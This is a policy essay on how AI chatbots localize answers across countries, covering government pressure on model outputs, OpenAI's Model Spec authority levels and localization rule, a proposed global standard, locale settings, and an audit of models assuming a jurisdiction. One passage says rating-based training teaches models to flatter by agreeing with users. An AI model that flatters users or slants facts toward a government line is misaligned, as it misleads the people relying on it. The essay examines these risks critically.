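Abu Dhabi has since signed agreements with OpenAI, after its crown prince met Sam Altman, the company's chief executive (The National, *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*, 2026). The four agreements cover government services, energy, investment and education (Free Press Journal, *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*). A senior official said the partnership began in early 2026 (Essaid, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, 2026), about when Semafor's story appeared. It is unclear whether the deals include the specialized model. Meanwhile, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026) has made a rival product, Microsoft 365 Copilot,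 the government's standard AI tool for office work, on condition that all processing happens inside the UAE, which gives the state control over where its data goes without changing what the model says.

A government has a decent claim to set the defaults of software that its own staff use. Ministries already tell their press officers what to call disputed territories, and few people think that improper. The claim is weaker when the output reaches the public. Abu Dhabi hopes to cut processing times for government services from days to minutes, and if a model drafts the replies, residents could receive the monarchy's line in what looks like routine correspondence. In the first pilot of its wider programme, for food imports, AI helps with regulatory checks and officials make the final decisions. Their review protects an importer from a wrong ruling, but an official who approves a letter may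 not notice a slant in it, or may not want to remove it.

The arguments for deferring to governments also depend on the public knowing about the deference. Everyone could read the Lake America order, and within days Canadian politicians were mocking it and Democrats in Congress were planning a bill against it. A political position added in training doesn't appear in the Federal Register, so unless OpenAI or the UAE published it, people could only infer it from the model's answers.

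OpenAI's independence from the UAE government is also open to question. Its partner on the project is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. MGX, an investment firm that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. These ties make it hard for OpenAI to present deference to the government as neutrality. Such deference is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, which announced the UAE as the first partner in a programme for governments "rooted in democratic values".

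### Laws that dictate what models say

In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 required AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibited output that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The measures applied to services for the public in mainland China and exempted companies and universities that developed or used models without offering them to the public. If a foreign service broke the rules, the regulator could have it blocked.

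"Core socialist values" is too vague to build a product around, so a technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, followed in February 2024. It required developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and check a random sample of 1,000, of which the model had to answer at least 90% acceptably. A second bank held questions the model should decline, and the model had to decline at least 95% of those sampled. A third held questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model could decline no more than 5% of those sampled.

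The 5% limit matters because the easiest way to obey a censorship law is to say nothing. A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail. It has to discuss the subject acceptably, which brings the standard closer to dictating a position than to banning one. An advantage of the standard is that it is public, so developers and the state's critics can both find out what the state wants.

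The United States has used its power as a customer. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It did not cover private users' models. The order appears to reject a state line, but it also named "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that threatens reliable AI, so the government had decided in advance which views a neutral model would avoid. Vendors could meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions. Disclosure of this kind would greatly improve the Emirati arrangement.

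### Rewarding whoever controls the register

The obvious objection to relying on official sources is that it gives more power to those who already have it. NIAC worried that Google's usage rule would have helped Saddam Hussein, but under that rule he would still have had to get millions of people to say "Arabian Gulf". If the test is an official register, a ruler only has to change the register. NIAC wanted Google to trust authorities including the US Board on Geographic Names, which later renamed a gulf and a lake on orders. Trump got a new name onto Google's American maps within three days, which gives some encouragement to order more changes.

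Showing each country its own official name limits the damage one government can do. Trump's order changed what Americans see but, apart from some embedded maps, not what Canadians see. However, the people who most need protection from a government's version of events are usually those who live under it, and under this arrangement they see that version while foreigners see the alternatives.

Defenders of deference reply that the alternative is often no service at all. If ChatGPT left a country because of that country's rules on discussing gay rights, people there would also lose its help with chemistry homework and tax forms, and they still wouldn't get the discussion of gay rights. This argument is strong when a law actually compels the company, the restriction is narrow, and users learn that something is missing. OpenAI's reported plan for the global version in the UAE, with a notice whenever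 local law blocks an answer, roughly meets these conditions.

The reply doesn't work for Lake America, since MapQuest refused and gained customers. The Associated Press did lose access to presidential events for declining to prefer "Gulf of America", according to Common Dreams, but it kept publishing. The reply doesn't justify a political line in the UAE either, because OpenAI expects to keep offering the global version there whether or not officials get their own version. And a company's departure wouldn't always leave people with nothing. Users in heavily censored countries may turn to open models that run on their own devices without restrictions, according to Semafor, although a model small enough for a phone is a poor replacement for ChatGPT.

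A company can also report a government's decision without adopting it. National Geographic explains in its map policy that in 2025 the US gave the name "Gulf of America" to the area between its coastline and its maritime boundaries with Mexico and Cuba. That statement is accurate whatever one thinks of the name. A map label has little room for such an explanation, but a chatbot can easily write "Lake Ontario, which the US government has called Lake America since August 2026". Where the law forbids any mention of a dispute, even that sentence would be illegal, and the company would have to remove it or leave the market.

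## The case for one global standard with limited local variation

A company could keep the substance of its AI model's answers the same everywhere and vary only the presentation. The model would answer Estonians in Estonian and assume that a question from Vienna about notice periods concerns Austrian law, but its answers about Crimea or vaccines would be the same in every country. If the company showed each country its own government's version of events, it would tell people different things depending on where they live.

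The simplest reason for a global standard is that facts don't change at borders. A vaccine that is safe in Lisbon is also safe in Lagos, and a chatbot that became vague about it wherever many people had doubts would fail the users who most needed an answer. Supporters similarly argue that people have the same basic rights wherever they live. Someone whose government and neighbours are both hostile to them has the most to gain from a source of information that is independent of both.

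A fixed standard also makes it easier for a company to refuse government requests to change its model's answers, because it can point to a published rule against such changes. If it has already changed answers for one government, it will struggle to explain to the next why it won't do the same.

Finally, outsiders can check whether a company follows a single standard. People in two countries can ask the model the same question and compare the answers. The company would need to explain why the accounts of a war differ, but not why the date formats do.

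### OpenAI's levels of authority

The most explicit example is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version gives each instruction one of five levels of authority, and when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Who can override it | Example |
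|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nobody | Don't produce hateful content about protected groups |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a message it adds to the conversation | OpenAI | Comply with applicable laws |
| Developer | A business that builds on OpenAI's models, or a default in the Spec | OpenAI or the developer | Answer only in metric units |
| User | The person using the product, or a default in the Spec | OpenAI, the developer or the user, explicitly | Take an objective point of view |
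| Guideline | The Spec only | Any of them, even by implication | Don't avoid a topic just because it is controversial |

For localization, the important boundary is between the "user" and "guideline" levels. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing, because avoiding swearing is only a guideline. Objectivity is a user-level default, one level higher, so hints can't override it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls user-level defaults "anchors for trust and predictability". If someone writes in Russian, the model can take that as a reason to reply in Russian, but not as a request for the Russian government's account of the war.

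OpenAI's localization rule relies on the same boundary. In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, localization should never override anything above guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI put this rule less formally in its February 2026 statement on localization, which said that tone may change but the balance of facts may not. If the law requires a model to leave something out, the model must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything it has added because of a law.

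These rules handle the easier kinds of default well. Asking clarifying questions is only a guideline, so a version of ChatGPT for Austria could assume Austrian employment law without asking. The name "Lake America" is a slightly harder case. No law requires a chatbot to use the new name, so Americans and Canadians should get the same facts about it. The American version could put "Lake America" first if the order of the two names counts as tone, but not if it counts as substance.

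Norms are harder still, because OpenAI also wants localized systems to reflect "cultural norms and values". OpenAI wants models to describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives on most ethical questions without taking a side, but to state clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. One of the Spec's examples concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The good answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions that some of their rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds, while the bad answer recommends replacing them with modern courts.

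### The Estonian pilot

The only localized version named in OpenAI's February statement is a pilot for students in Estonia. It is part of ChatGPT Edu, the edition for educational institutions. Adapting it to the local curriculum should be mostly uncontroversial, because a student revising for an Estonian exam needs help with the topics on that exam, preferably using their teacher's methods.

But a curriculum also contains claims about the world. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, while Russian officials have long maintained that Estonia consented to join. A model that follows the Estonian curriculum doesn't break OpenAI's rule, because the evidence supports the Estonian account. But if a country's curriculum left out crimes committed by its own army, a model couldn't both follow the curriculum and preserve the balance of facts, as the rule requires.

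### What has changed since

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarize an August 2026 update on teenagers, false premises and the models' own limits, and list no change to localization. A larger revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document now centres on five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, also reports a new section on following social norms. That section could matter a great deal for localization, since norms vary so much from place to place.

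The localization rule has probably survived, since it is one of OpenAI's "red-line principles". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found those principles unchanged and the levels of authority "fundamentally unchanged".

OpenAI moved one rule, on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, from root level to user level. That change has little to do with localization, but it shows a weakness in the design. The localization rule protects only what is above guideline level, and OpenAI decides what goes there. If OpenAI moved objectivity down one level, to guideline level, local versions could depart from it without any change to the localization rule.

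In the October 2025 version, the important principle "No topic is off limits" was already only a guideline, the lowest level of authority, even though OpenAI illustrated it with a question about Tiananmen Square that the model was supposed to answer in full. On its own, the localization rule would let a regional version avoid the subject. Other rules would probably prevent this, since the user-level rule against lying also covers deliberately withholding important information. Still, it's strange to give the lowest level of protection to the principle that censors are most likely to attack.

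Microsoft also published its own rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin notes, and Anthropic has written a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. Rules have an advantage here, because checking whether a model gave two countries the same facts is easier than checking whether it showed good character in both. But good judgment may work better in cases nobody planned for, such as a lake being renamed overnight.

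### How far the legal exception reaches

Governments decide how large the exception for legal compliance is, because they write the laws. Suppose OpenAI refuses to soften its models' account of a massacre because softening it would change the balance of facts. A government can then pass a law requiring the change, and OpenAI can no longer rely on its localization rule to refuse.

OpenAI's exception for local law is subject to its red-line principles, so no law can justify using its models for persecution or mass surveillance. The models should also provide safety-critical information where those principles require it. The exception covers legal requirements but not political pressure. It would not have excused Google for renaming Lake Ontario, because the president's order didn't bind Google. In this respect OpenAI's rule is much better than following official sources.

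The most valuable limit is the notice to users. Someone who learns that the law has removed part of an answer about a protest knows to look elsewhere. Censors want to prevent that, so a determined government would ban the notice too. In such cases, Kazeev and Phan suggest that the developer publish a general description of the legal restrictions it applies in each country. OpenAI promises a notice in every affected response, so if a law banned notices, it would have to break that promise, break the law or leave the country.

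Forced additions are more worrying than forced omissions. OpenAI requires models to label any information they add because of a law, but its rule on legal compliance doesn't require the information to be true. The rule against lying is at user level, so the legal exception could override it. In principle, a government could make ChatGPT state a falsehood, with a label as the user's only protection. OpenAI would have some basis for refusing, because the same rule prohibits models from undermining people's ability to form informed opinions.

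Kazeev and Phan draw a clearer line between forced omissions and forced falsehoods. They expect developers to accept some omissions, such as those required by Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people have search engines remove some results about them. They add that a model can often avoid a forced falsehood by declining to discuss the subject, if the law permits silence. OpenAI would do well to adopt this distinction explicitly.

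The exception will leave nearly all of the rule in place in countries where few laws restrict speech. In countries with many such laws, the facts a model presents could be far from balanced, and the main benefit of the rule would be that users know it.

### Versions the rule doesn't cover

The Model Spec applies wherever OpenAI's models run, but OpenAI makes its commitment on localization only for products it offers directly to consumers. It encourages, but doesn't require, outside developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles. A version built for a government, such as the one planned for the UAE, could therefore fall outside the commitment. The Estonian pilot may too, since ChatGPT Edu is a product for institutions.

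Without that commitment, a developer can override objectivity with a single instruction. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A ministry could use the same freedom to have its chatbot explain a disputed election from the government's point of view. The red-line principles, which prohibit manipulation and "eroding participation in civic processes", would still apply. A chatbot that gave opposition voters the wrong polling date would clearly violate them, but one that praised the ruling party's economic record might not.

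OpenAI gives developers this freedom because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. That is reasonable to expect of airlines and shops, but not of a ministry, because someone renewing a residence permit can't go to a competing one. OpenAI adds that users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. This helps only if the government allows ChatGPT in the country and the user realizes they need a second opinion.

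In March 2026, OpenAI described a further commitment never to use system messages, the instructions it adds to conversations, to intentionally compromise objectivity. This commitment also covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI might lose some customers if it extended these commitments to government versions. It reported in its February statement that governments want "sovereign AI", and a government that has paid for a sovereign system may not see why it should accept an American company's idea of balance.

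A compromise would exempt tools that only officials use but apply the consumer rules to any tool that answers the public. Governments could still decide how their own staff describe a border, and residents would at least find out when the law had changed an answer.

### The argument for a common floor

OpenAI's rules specify where local variation must stop but give little reason for stopping there. Kazeev and Phan offer an argument for such a limit in a paper for a 2026 workshop on adapting AI to diverse values. They reject the idea that a model should reflect the values of whatever population it serves.

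The case for a global standard starts with how developers train models. People rate a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers that they rate highly. Because raters reward agreement more reliably than correction, models learn to flatter. Training models separately for each region would produce models that agree with each region's majority, even where the majority is mistaken or its habits are harmful.

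Kazeev and Phan give the example of wasta, the Arabic term for using personal connections to get things done. About nine in ten survey respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs this way. A model that adapted to the practice would help users take part in it, which would entrench it further. The problem extends to Europe, where 68% of people agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. Kazeev and Phan argue that people who rely on such practices would still prefer to live in a fairer society, and that AI should be guided by that preference rather than by the practices.

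The figures on physical punishment support this better than those on corruption. In a given month, adults use violent discipline on roughly 80% of the world's children aged 2 to 14, yet only about 30% of adults believe raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Basing a default on common practice would mean endorsing something most adults don't consider necessary.

Kazeev and Phan therefore propose a fixed minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and welcome variation above it. If a user asks "Is this contract enforceable?" without naming a country, the model should preferably ask which one, or else infer it from the user's location, language or earlier messages. They say models usually assume American law because of how developers train and test them, and they don't consider that assumption neutral. Advice can also vary where societies differ over legitimate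 goals. For example, career advice that assumes everyone puts personal ambition ahead of family would be bad advice for many people.

Proponents of a global standard distinguish the floor from other values because each part of it has an external benchmark. A statement is accurate if it matches reality, and advice is competent if it gets good results. Honesty depends on whether the model's statements match what it internally represents as true, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably to everyone. An opinion poll can't change any of these. Views about gender roles have no comparable benchmark, so a developer who wants a model to reflect them can only count opinions.

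This argument is strong for holding facts constant but weaker for rights. The accuracy requirement would stop a regional version from calling homosexuality an illness, but not from telling users that same-sex relationships are immoral, because no measurement can show that a moral judgment is false. The lawfulness requirement might even support that judgment, since 67 countries criminalize consensual same-sex activity, although Kazeev and Phan stress that they don't mean obedience to every statute. OpenAI names human rights as a separate commitment, which is less tidy but more effective. A company that thinks equal treatment shouldn't depend on where a user lives has to defend that as a moral position.

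Culture can also influence the judgments needed to apply the floor. A Lebanese graduate who asks an uncle for an introduction is doing much the same thing as an American who asks a former classmate, but Americans call their version networking, and career guides recommend it. A model that lectured the Lebanese graduate and coached the American would be enforcing American manners as if they were part of the rule of law.

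### Whether the standard is really global

The most common objection to a global standard is that it is just one culture's default under another name. Kazeev and Phan raise this forcefully against their own proposal, calling the floor a "Western post-Enlightenment bundle". They concede that their choice of external benchmarks comes from a particular tradition, but reply that what matters is whether a standard can be checked against something other than opinion.

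The reply works for accuracy. If an Austrian worker is legally owed six weeks' notice, an answer that gives a different figure is wrong, regardless of which culture the norm of checking facts came from. The reply works less well for competence, because someone has to decide which results count. Kazeev and Phan note that advice about education could aim at higher earnings, personal autonomy or civic cohesion, and they let the user's goal determine which. But defaults matter most when the user hasn't stated a goal, and the floor can't supply one.

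They tolerate local conventions except for imperial units, which they call "an offense against science and common sense". This is presumably a joke, but by their own test, miles are as legitimate as month-first dates. The exception shows how easily people writing a universal standard can build their own tastes into it.

OpenAI's standard is open to the same objection. OpenAI employees write the Model Spec and approve the final text, although the company credits many changes to public feedback. The October 2025 version has one example about jirgas and another about Toronto's mayor, but others concern the US electoral college, SAT scores, affirmative action and an American tax credit. OpenAI's models also often assume American law and spelling. This suggests that Americans have had the most influence on which questions the standard handles carefully, but it doesn't undermine the rule that facts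 should stay the same everywhere.

The promise to preserve the "balance" of facts is harder to defend. OpenAI tells models to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. The evidence is the same everywhere, but acceptance varies by region. In surveys cited by Kazeev and Phan, majorities in much of the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa reject homosexuality, so an answer about gay rights that seems balanced in Amsterdam may seem one-sided in Kampala.

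OpenAI's rule on objectivity doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. If it means acceptance in the user's country, the balance of views will differ by region, which the localization rule prohibits. If it means acceptance worldwide, Dutch users will see more space given to views that few people around them hold. And if models learn the balance from their training text, the people who publish the most will set it for everyone.

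Even so, the objection doesn't show that local standards would be better. Someone has to write those too, often the governments or majorities that dissenters want protection from. Many dissidents appeal to universal rights because their own country's institutions have failed them, and telling them that accuracy is a Western value wouldn't help them.

OpenAI could avoid part of the problem by having its models attribute opinions to the places where they are common. A model can report that most people in the Netherlands accept same-sex relationships and most people in Uganda don't, and that statement is equally true in both countries. OpenAI would still have to decide which view its models explain first and how much space they give each.

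## The case for letting each user decide

A person's region is only a rough guide to which default suits them. Whether a default comes from local usage, a government or a company's global standard, it will be wrong for some users, and often only they can tell. A good system therefore lets users change the default, and asks them to choose first when a wrong one would cause serious problems.

Letting each user decide avoids several of the disputes in the other approaches. If each Canadian can pick a date format, nobody has to work out what Canadians in general prefer. Users also know which country they work in better than any panel of linguists or official register does.

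W3C's *Is it a good idea to use the HTTP Accept-Language header*, a guide from the main standards body for the web, gives an example of how often a guess can be wrong. If a browser reports only that a visitor prefers German, an online shop has to guess which currency to use. Germany has 83 million people, Austria has 8 million, and Switzerland has 8 million, of whom 65% speak German. Euros are the wrong guess for 5.4% of German speakers, or just over 5 million people. A shop might accept that risk, but W3C points out that asking the visitor is a lot simpler.

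On the same figures, a chatbot that assumed German employment law for everyone writing in German would also be wrong for Austrians, bringing the total to about 13 million people, or 14%.

### How software records a person's choices

A locale label such as en-GB can include a list of personal overrides. The Unicode Consortium defines a short code, or key, for each setting a person might want to change, and each key takes a value.

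Consider a Thai nurse in Chicago who learned British English. She counts years in the Buddhist calendar, starts her week on Monday, and prefers a 24-hour clock and metric units, but she is paid in dollars. This label describes her preferences:

`en-GB-u-ca-buddhist-fw-mon-hc-h23-ms-metric-rg-uszzzz`

| Piece | Meaning |
|---|---|
| en | English |
| GB | As used in the United Kingdom |
| u | The overrides start here |
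| ca-buddhist | Calendar: Thai Buddhist, the same as the usual Western one except for the year |
| fw-mon | First day of the week: Monday |
| hc-h23 | Hour cycle: hours run from 0 to 23 |
| ms-metric | Measurement system: metric |
| rg-uszzzz | Region override: take other regional defaults, such as currency, from the United States |

The keys go in alphabetical order so that two programs write the same preferences the same way. The letters "zzzz" stand for the whole country. A code for part of a country can replace them, as in "usca" for California.

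The "rg" key is the most useful here because it separates the language someone reads from the place whose conventions they use. The shorter label en-GB-u-rg-uszzzz would give the nurse British spelling and day-first dates, with American currency, weeks, clocks and units. Her other keys then replace the American values she doesn't want. Anything she hasn't set is inherited from more general data.

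The choices can be very narrow. Another key, "mu", changes only the temperature scale, so an American can keep miles and pounds but read the weather in Celsius.

An engineer in Vienna who likes British spelling could use the locale en-GB-u-rg-atzzzz, and software would then keep British English but show amounts in euros. AI models likewise need to separate the language of a reply from the country whose law it describes.

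### How products guess where someone is

Most people never write a label like this, so products rely on other signals. According to Google's *Gulf of America name change in the U.S.*, the Google Maps app picks a country using the phone's SIM card, network and locale. On the web, Google Maps uses the region chosen in the user's Search settings, or the device's location if they haven't chosen one, so an American with a laptop can presumably get "Gulf of Mexico" back by choosing Mexico. For the app, Google lists only signals from the phone.

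Chatbots use a similar mixture. ChatGPT may estimate a user's country, state or city from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. It can also use the device's location if the user turns that on, and its searches may use facts saved from earlier chats. For location, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists the device's general area, the IP address, and any home or work address in the user's Google account.

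Each signal misplaces somebody:

| Signal | Whom it can misplace |
|---|---|
| SIM card | A migrant who has kept their old number |
| Mobile network | A tourist, or someone who lives near a border |
| Language of the device or browser | A Mexican who lives in the United States |
| IP address | Someone whose VPN or office network connects through another country |
| Saved address or earlier chat | Someone who has moved |
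| Region chosen in settings | Someone who chose it years ago, or for another purpose |

Shared computers are another problem. In a discussion on a web-standards forum, npdoty and cvrebert (2015) considered why websites don't just trust the language settings on a visitor's computer. One reason was that a traveller in a foreign web café may be unable to read the computer's language or change its settings. But the thread also includes the opposite complaint, that many sites guess a visitor's language from their IP address even though the browser has already sent a list of languages the visitor chose. This practice is hard to defend because it overrides the visitor's stated choice with a guess.

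Even perfectly accurate location data wouldn't always identify the right country. Someone who lives in Bratislava may commute to a job in Vienna. A woman in Toronto may be asking about her mother's pension in Lisbon. No signal from a phone reveals which country the user has in mind, so the chatbot has to learn it from the user.

Privacy is another reason to ask users. DuckDuckGo's chatbot service, Duck.ai, can guess the user's nearest city and include it in the instructions it sends to the AI model, without passing on the IP address. The setting is off by default. This protects people who don't want to share their location, but for anyone who leaves it off, the only clue to their location may be the language they write in.

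More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*. The most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, each of which is official in several countries with different laws.

### What models assume when nobody names a country

The audit by Wang and Suresh, of Brown University, tested how models respond when language is the only clue to location. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". They removed every mention of a country, statute or agency that could reveal a location, and a bilingual researcher prepared matching English and Chinese versions.

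The researchers gave the prompts to four models from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered each prompt in both languages under three conditions: with no added instructions, with instructions to be a helpful assistant and answer "directly and concisely", and with instructions to give only its single best response.

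A bilingual annotator, who couldn't see which model had written each answer, labelled all 2,520 by hand. The annotator recorded whether each answer assumed the United States, China or some other single jurisdiction, compared several countries, stayed generic, or failed to address the question.

| Added instruction | Models' developers | English answers assuming the US | Chinese answers assuming China | All answers assuming a single jurisdiction |
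|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | American | 29.2% | 42.9% | 37.1% |
| None | Chinese | 16.1% | 61.7% | 44.4% |
| Be helpful and concise | American | 30.0% | 44.6% | 38.3% |
| Be helpful and concise | Chinese | 18.9% | 46.1% | 34.7% |
| Give one answer | American | 69.6% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Give one answer | Chinese | 81.1% | 46.1% | 71.7% |

The headline figures of 74.5% and 53.3% combine the last two rows, so they describe models under pressure. Without that pressure, most answers in English were more cautious, comparing several countries or keeping to general principles. Answers in Chinese assumed a country more often.

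The language of the question mattered more than where the developer was based. When told to give one answer in English, the Chinese models assumed American rules more often than the American models did, and the American models chose a third jurisdiction 21.2% of the time. In Chinese, more than a third of answers from both groups stayed generic despite the same instruction.

Models also differed a lot. Across all three conditions, GPT-5.4 assumed the United States in 25.0% of its English answers, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 53.9%. So the assumption probably isn't an unavoidable result of training on English text, and developers could reduce it.

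In the third condition, an instruction to give a short, decisive answer roughly doubled the share of answers that assumed a single jurisdiction. The instruction added no information about the user and only made the models less likely to express uncertainty. This matters in practice because businesses that build on these models often want short, decisive answers.

To check the reliability of the labels, a second bilingual coder relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 125, or 83.3%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78 for the full set of labels and 0.72 for the simpler question of whether an answer assumed a particular jurisdiction at all. Most of the disagreements were therefore probably about that question, and few were about which country an answer assumed. The direction of the results is more reliable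 than the exact percentages.

In all seven models and all three conditions, Chinese prompts led to more answers based on China, and English prompts to more based on the United States. Removing any one model or group of topics didn't change the direction of the effect. Its size is much less certain. For American models with no added instruction, switching from English to Chinese raised the share of answers based on China by 42.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 17 to 65.

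Wang and Suresh acknowledge the limits of their study. Their prompts are bare phrases, while people asking for help usually give some details and can answer follow-up questions. They didn't study whether users notice when an answer assumes the wrong country, or whether they act on it. They tested only two languages and can't tell whether the pattern comes from training text, human feedback, differences in translation or hidden instructions from the companies. They also didn't give the models a location, whereas ChatGPT may have an estimate from the user's IP address. OpenAI describes using that estimate for restaurants, local news and weather, so it isn't clear that it would help with a question about employment law.

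### Most people keep the default

The most serious objection to letting users decide is that they seldom do, which has worried people in localization for years. Global by Design's *Users don't change settings* quotes an old survey in which fewer than 5% of users had changed any settings, and warns websites to be careful about detecting a visitor's language automatically.

Research on defaults in other fields supports the worry. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) recounts two well-known results. In one, 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when it was the default, but only 50% did when they had to select it. In the other, 82% of participants agreed to donate their organs when donation was the default, 42% when it wasn't, and 79% when there was no default and they had to choose.

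That last figure is evidence for asking people directly. It suggests that most participants were willing to donate, which was not apparent when the default was not to donate. Asking them gave a much more accurate picture of what they wanted than treating silence as a refusal.

Some defaults are less powerful. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* describes an analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, preselecting one of two options made people choose it about 27 percent more often. White notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the early studies did.

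For software, the best evidence is an experiment on search engines. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 desktop web users, nearly all of whom mainly used Google. They offered one group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. Participants then had no further reason to stay, and the researchers kept recording their searches. Of these Google users, 66% were still using Bing after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

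Of the people still using Bing at the end, 38% said they preferred it, but 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy. So roughly a fifth of the people who were paid to change to Bing for two days were still using it two months later without having decided to keep it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the effort of switching hardly matters and that 34% of users are persistently inattentive, so a simpler settings menu would do little for people who never think to open it.

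Another group in the experiment had to choose a search engine. Only 1.2% of Google users moved to Bing, while 14% of Bing users moved to Google. Asking people to choose therefore doesn't always change much, because many already have what they would have chosen. The participants were paid survey-takers with more education and higher incomes than Americans in general. People who are less comfortable with computers may be even less likely to change a setting.

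Chatbot users seem to behave similarly. In August 2025, Sam Altman reported that daily use of ChatGPT's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had risen from under 1% to 7% of free users and from 7% to 24% of subscribers to the paid Plus plan. Willison (2025) took this to show how few people had used the old menu to switch from the standard model to a better one. Some who stayed with the standard model may have preferred quick answers, but so many paying customers are unlikely to have weighed the options and decided against the stronger models.

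A regional default in a chatbot is harder to change than any of these. The people in the search experiment knew they had switched to Bing and had received instructions for changing the setting. Someone who gets German law instead of Austrian law may not know that the chatbot assumed anything. So the ability to change a default doesn't excuse a bad one, and developers should choose defaults as though most people will keep them. Developers still need another way to make the first guess, such as checking local usage or official sources.

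### When a question is worth asking

A question in the conversation is harder to overlook than a setting, but too many questions would make a chatbot exhausting. Wang and Suresh acknowledge this and add that the questions could most burden newcomers and international students, who may not know a country's legal terms. They recommend asking for the user's location when the rules depend heavily on the country and the user hasn't named one.

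Whether a model asks the user should depend on how much harm a wrong guess could do. Few people want a chatbot to ask whether they prefer "colour" or "color" before it writes a birthday message. But a question is worth asking to get a notice period right, especially if the answer affects whether someone resigns. OpenAI's models can already ask in such cases, though the rule that encourages it is only a guideline.

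Often a chatbot can answer without interrupting the user by stating its assumption first, as in "If you work in Austria, your employer must give you six weeks' notice." A reader in Munich will immediately see that the answer assumes the wrong country. Wang and Suresh suggest either doing this or briefly comparing several countries whenever an answer has to assume a country. Stating the assumption takes a few words and lets users correct a default they otherwise wouldn't see.

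The wording of a question also affects whether users can answer it. A person who works from home in Portugal for a Dutch company may not know which country's employment law applies, so asking "Which jurisdiction are you in?" leaves them to work out the legal issue themselves. The model can instead ask where they work and where their employer is, since they know both.

Memory can reduce the number of questions a chatbot asks. Once it has learned that someone works in Vienna, it needn't ask again next week. But people move and change jobs, and a remembered answer can become another default that nobody checks. When a mistake could have serious consequences, the chatbot should still say which country it is assuming.

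### What users can't choose

Users can choose only from the options that someone offers them. Serbia and Croatia keep the same time, so a single entry would be enough for a clock. The Unicode Consortium chose to maintain separate entries anyway, so that a Croat doesn't have to pick "Serbia time". An AI company that let people pick a regional version of its model would likewise have to decide which regions to offer and what to call them.

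Users shouldn't be able to choose the answer to some questions, such as whether a vaccine works. A personal setting also can't settle a dispute like the one over Crimea, because that dispute is about what other people see.

The law limits user choice more firmly. Philstar Tech (2025) reports that Google Maps has shown Crimea as part of Russia to users in Russia since the 2014 invasion, and that Google must often follow government policy to operate in a country. If a country requires maps to show a particular border, a menu that let users pick another one might break the law. So might a chatbot setting that turned off the UAE's restrictions for anyone who claimed to be in Canada. Governments would soon notice, and companies would have to rely on IP addresses whatever their users told them.

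This objection is right about censorship, but it doesn't apply to most of what users would want to choose. A person's location determines which law limits what a company may tell them, but they may be asking about the law of any country. A company could use the IP address to determine which limits apply and let the user say which country's law they are asking about. Someone in Dubai who asks about marriage in the Netherlands would then get an answer based on Dutch law, with a notice if the company had removed part of it to comply with Emirati law.

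## The case for decision by the people affected

A user can tell a chatbot which country's law they mean, but few people think to say how it should talk about death or marriage. Someone who types "I'm struggling with a loss" might get a reply that appeals to their faith or one that never mentions religion. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how far people's preferences can diverge. Common usage can't settle which reply should be the default, since a bereaved atheist in a religious country may not want to hear about God. Governments have no special authority on how to console people either.

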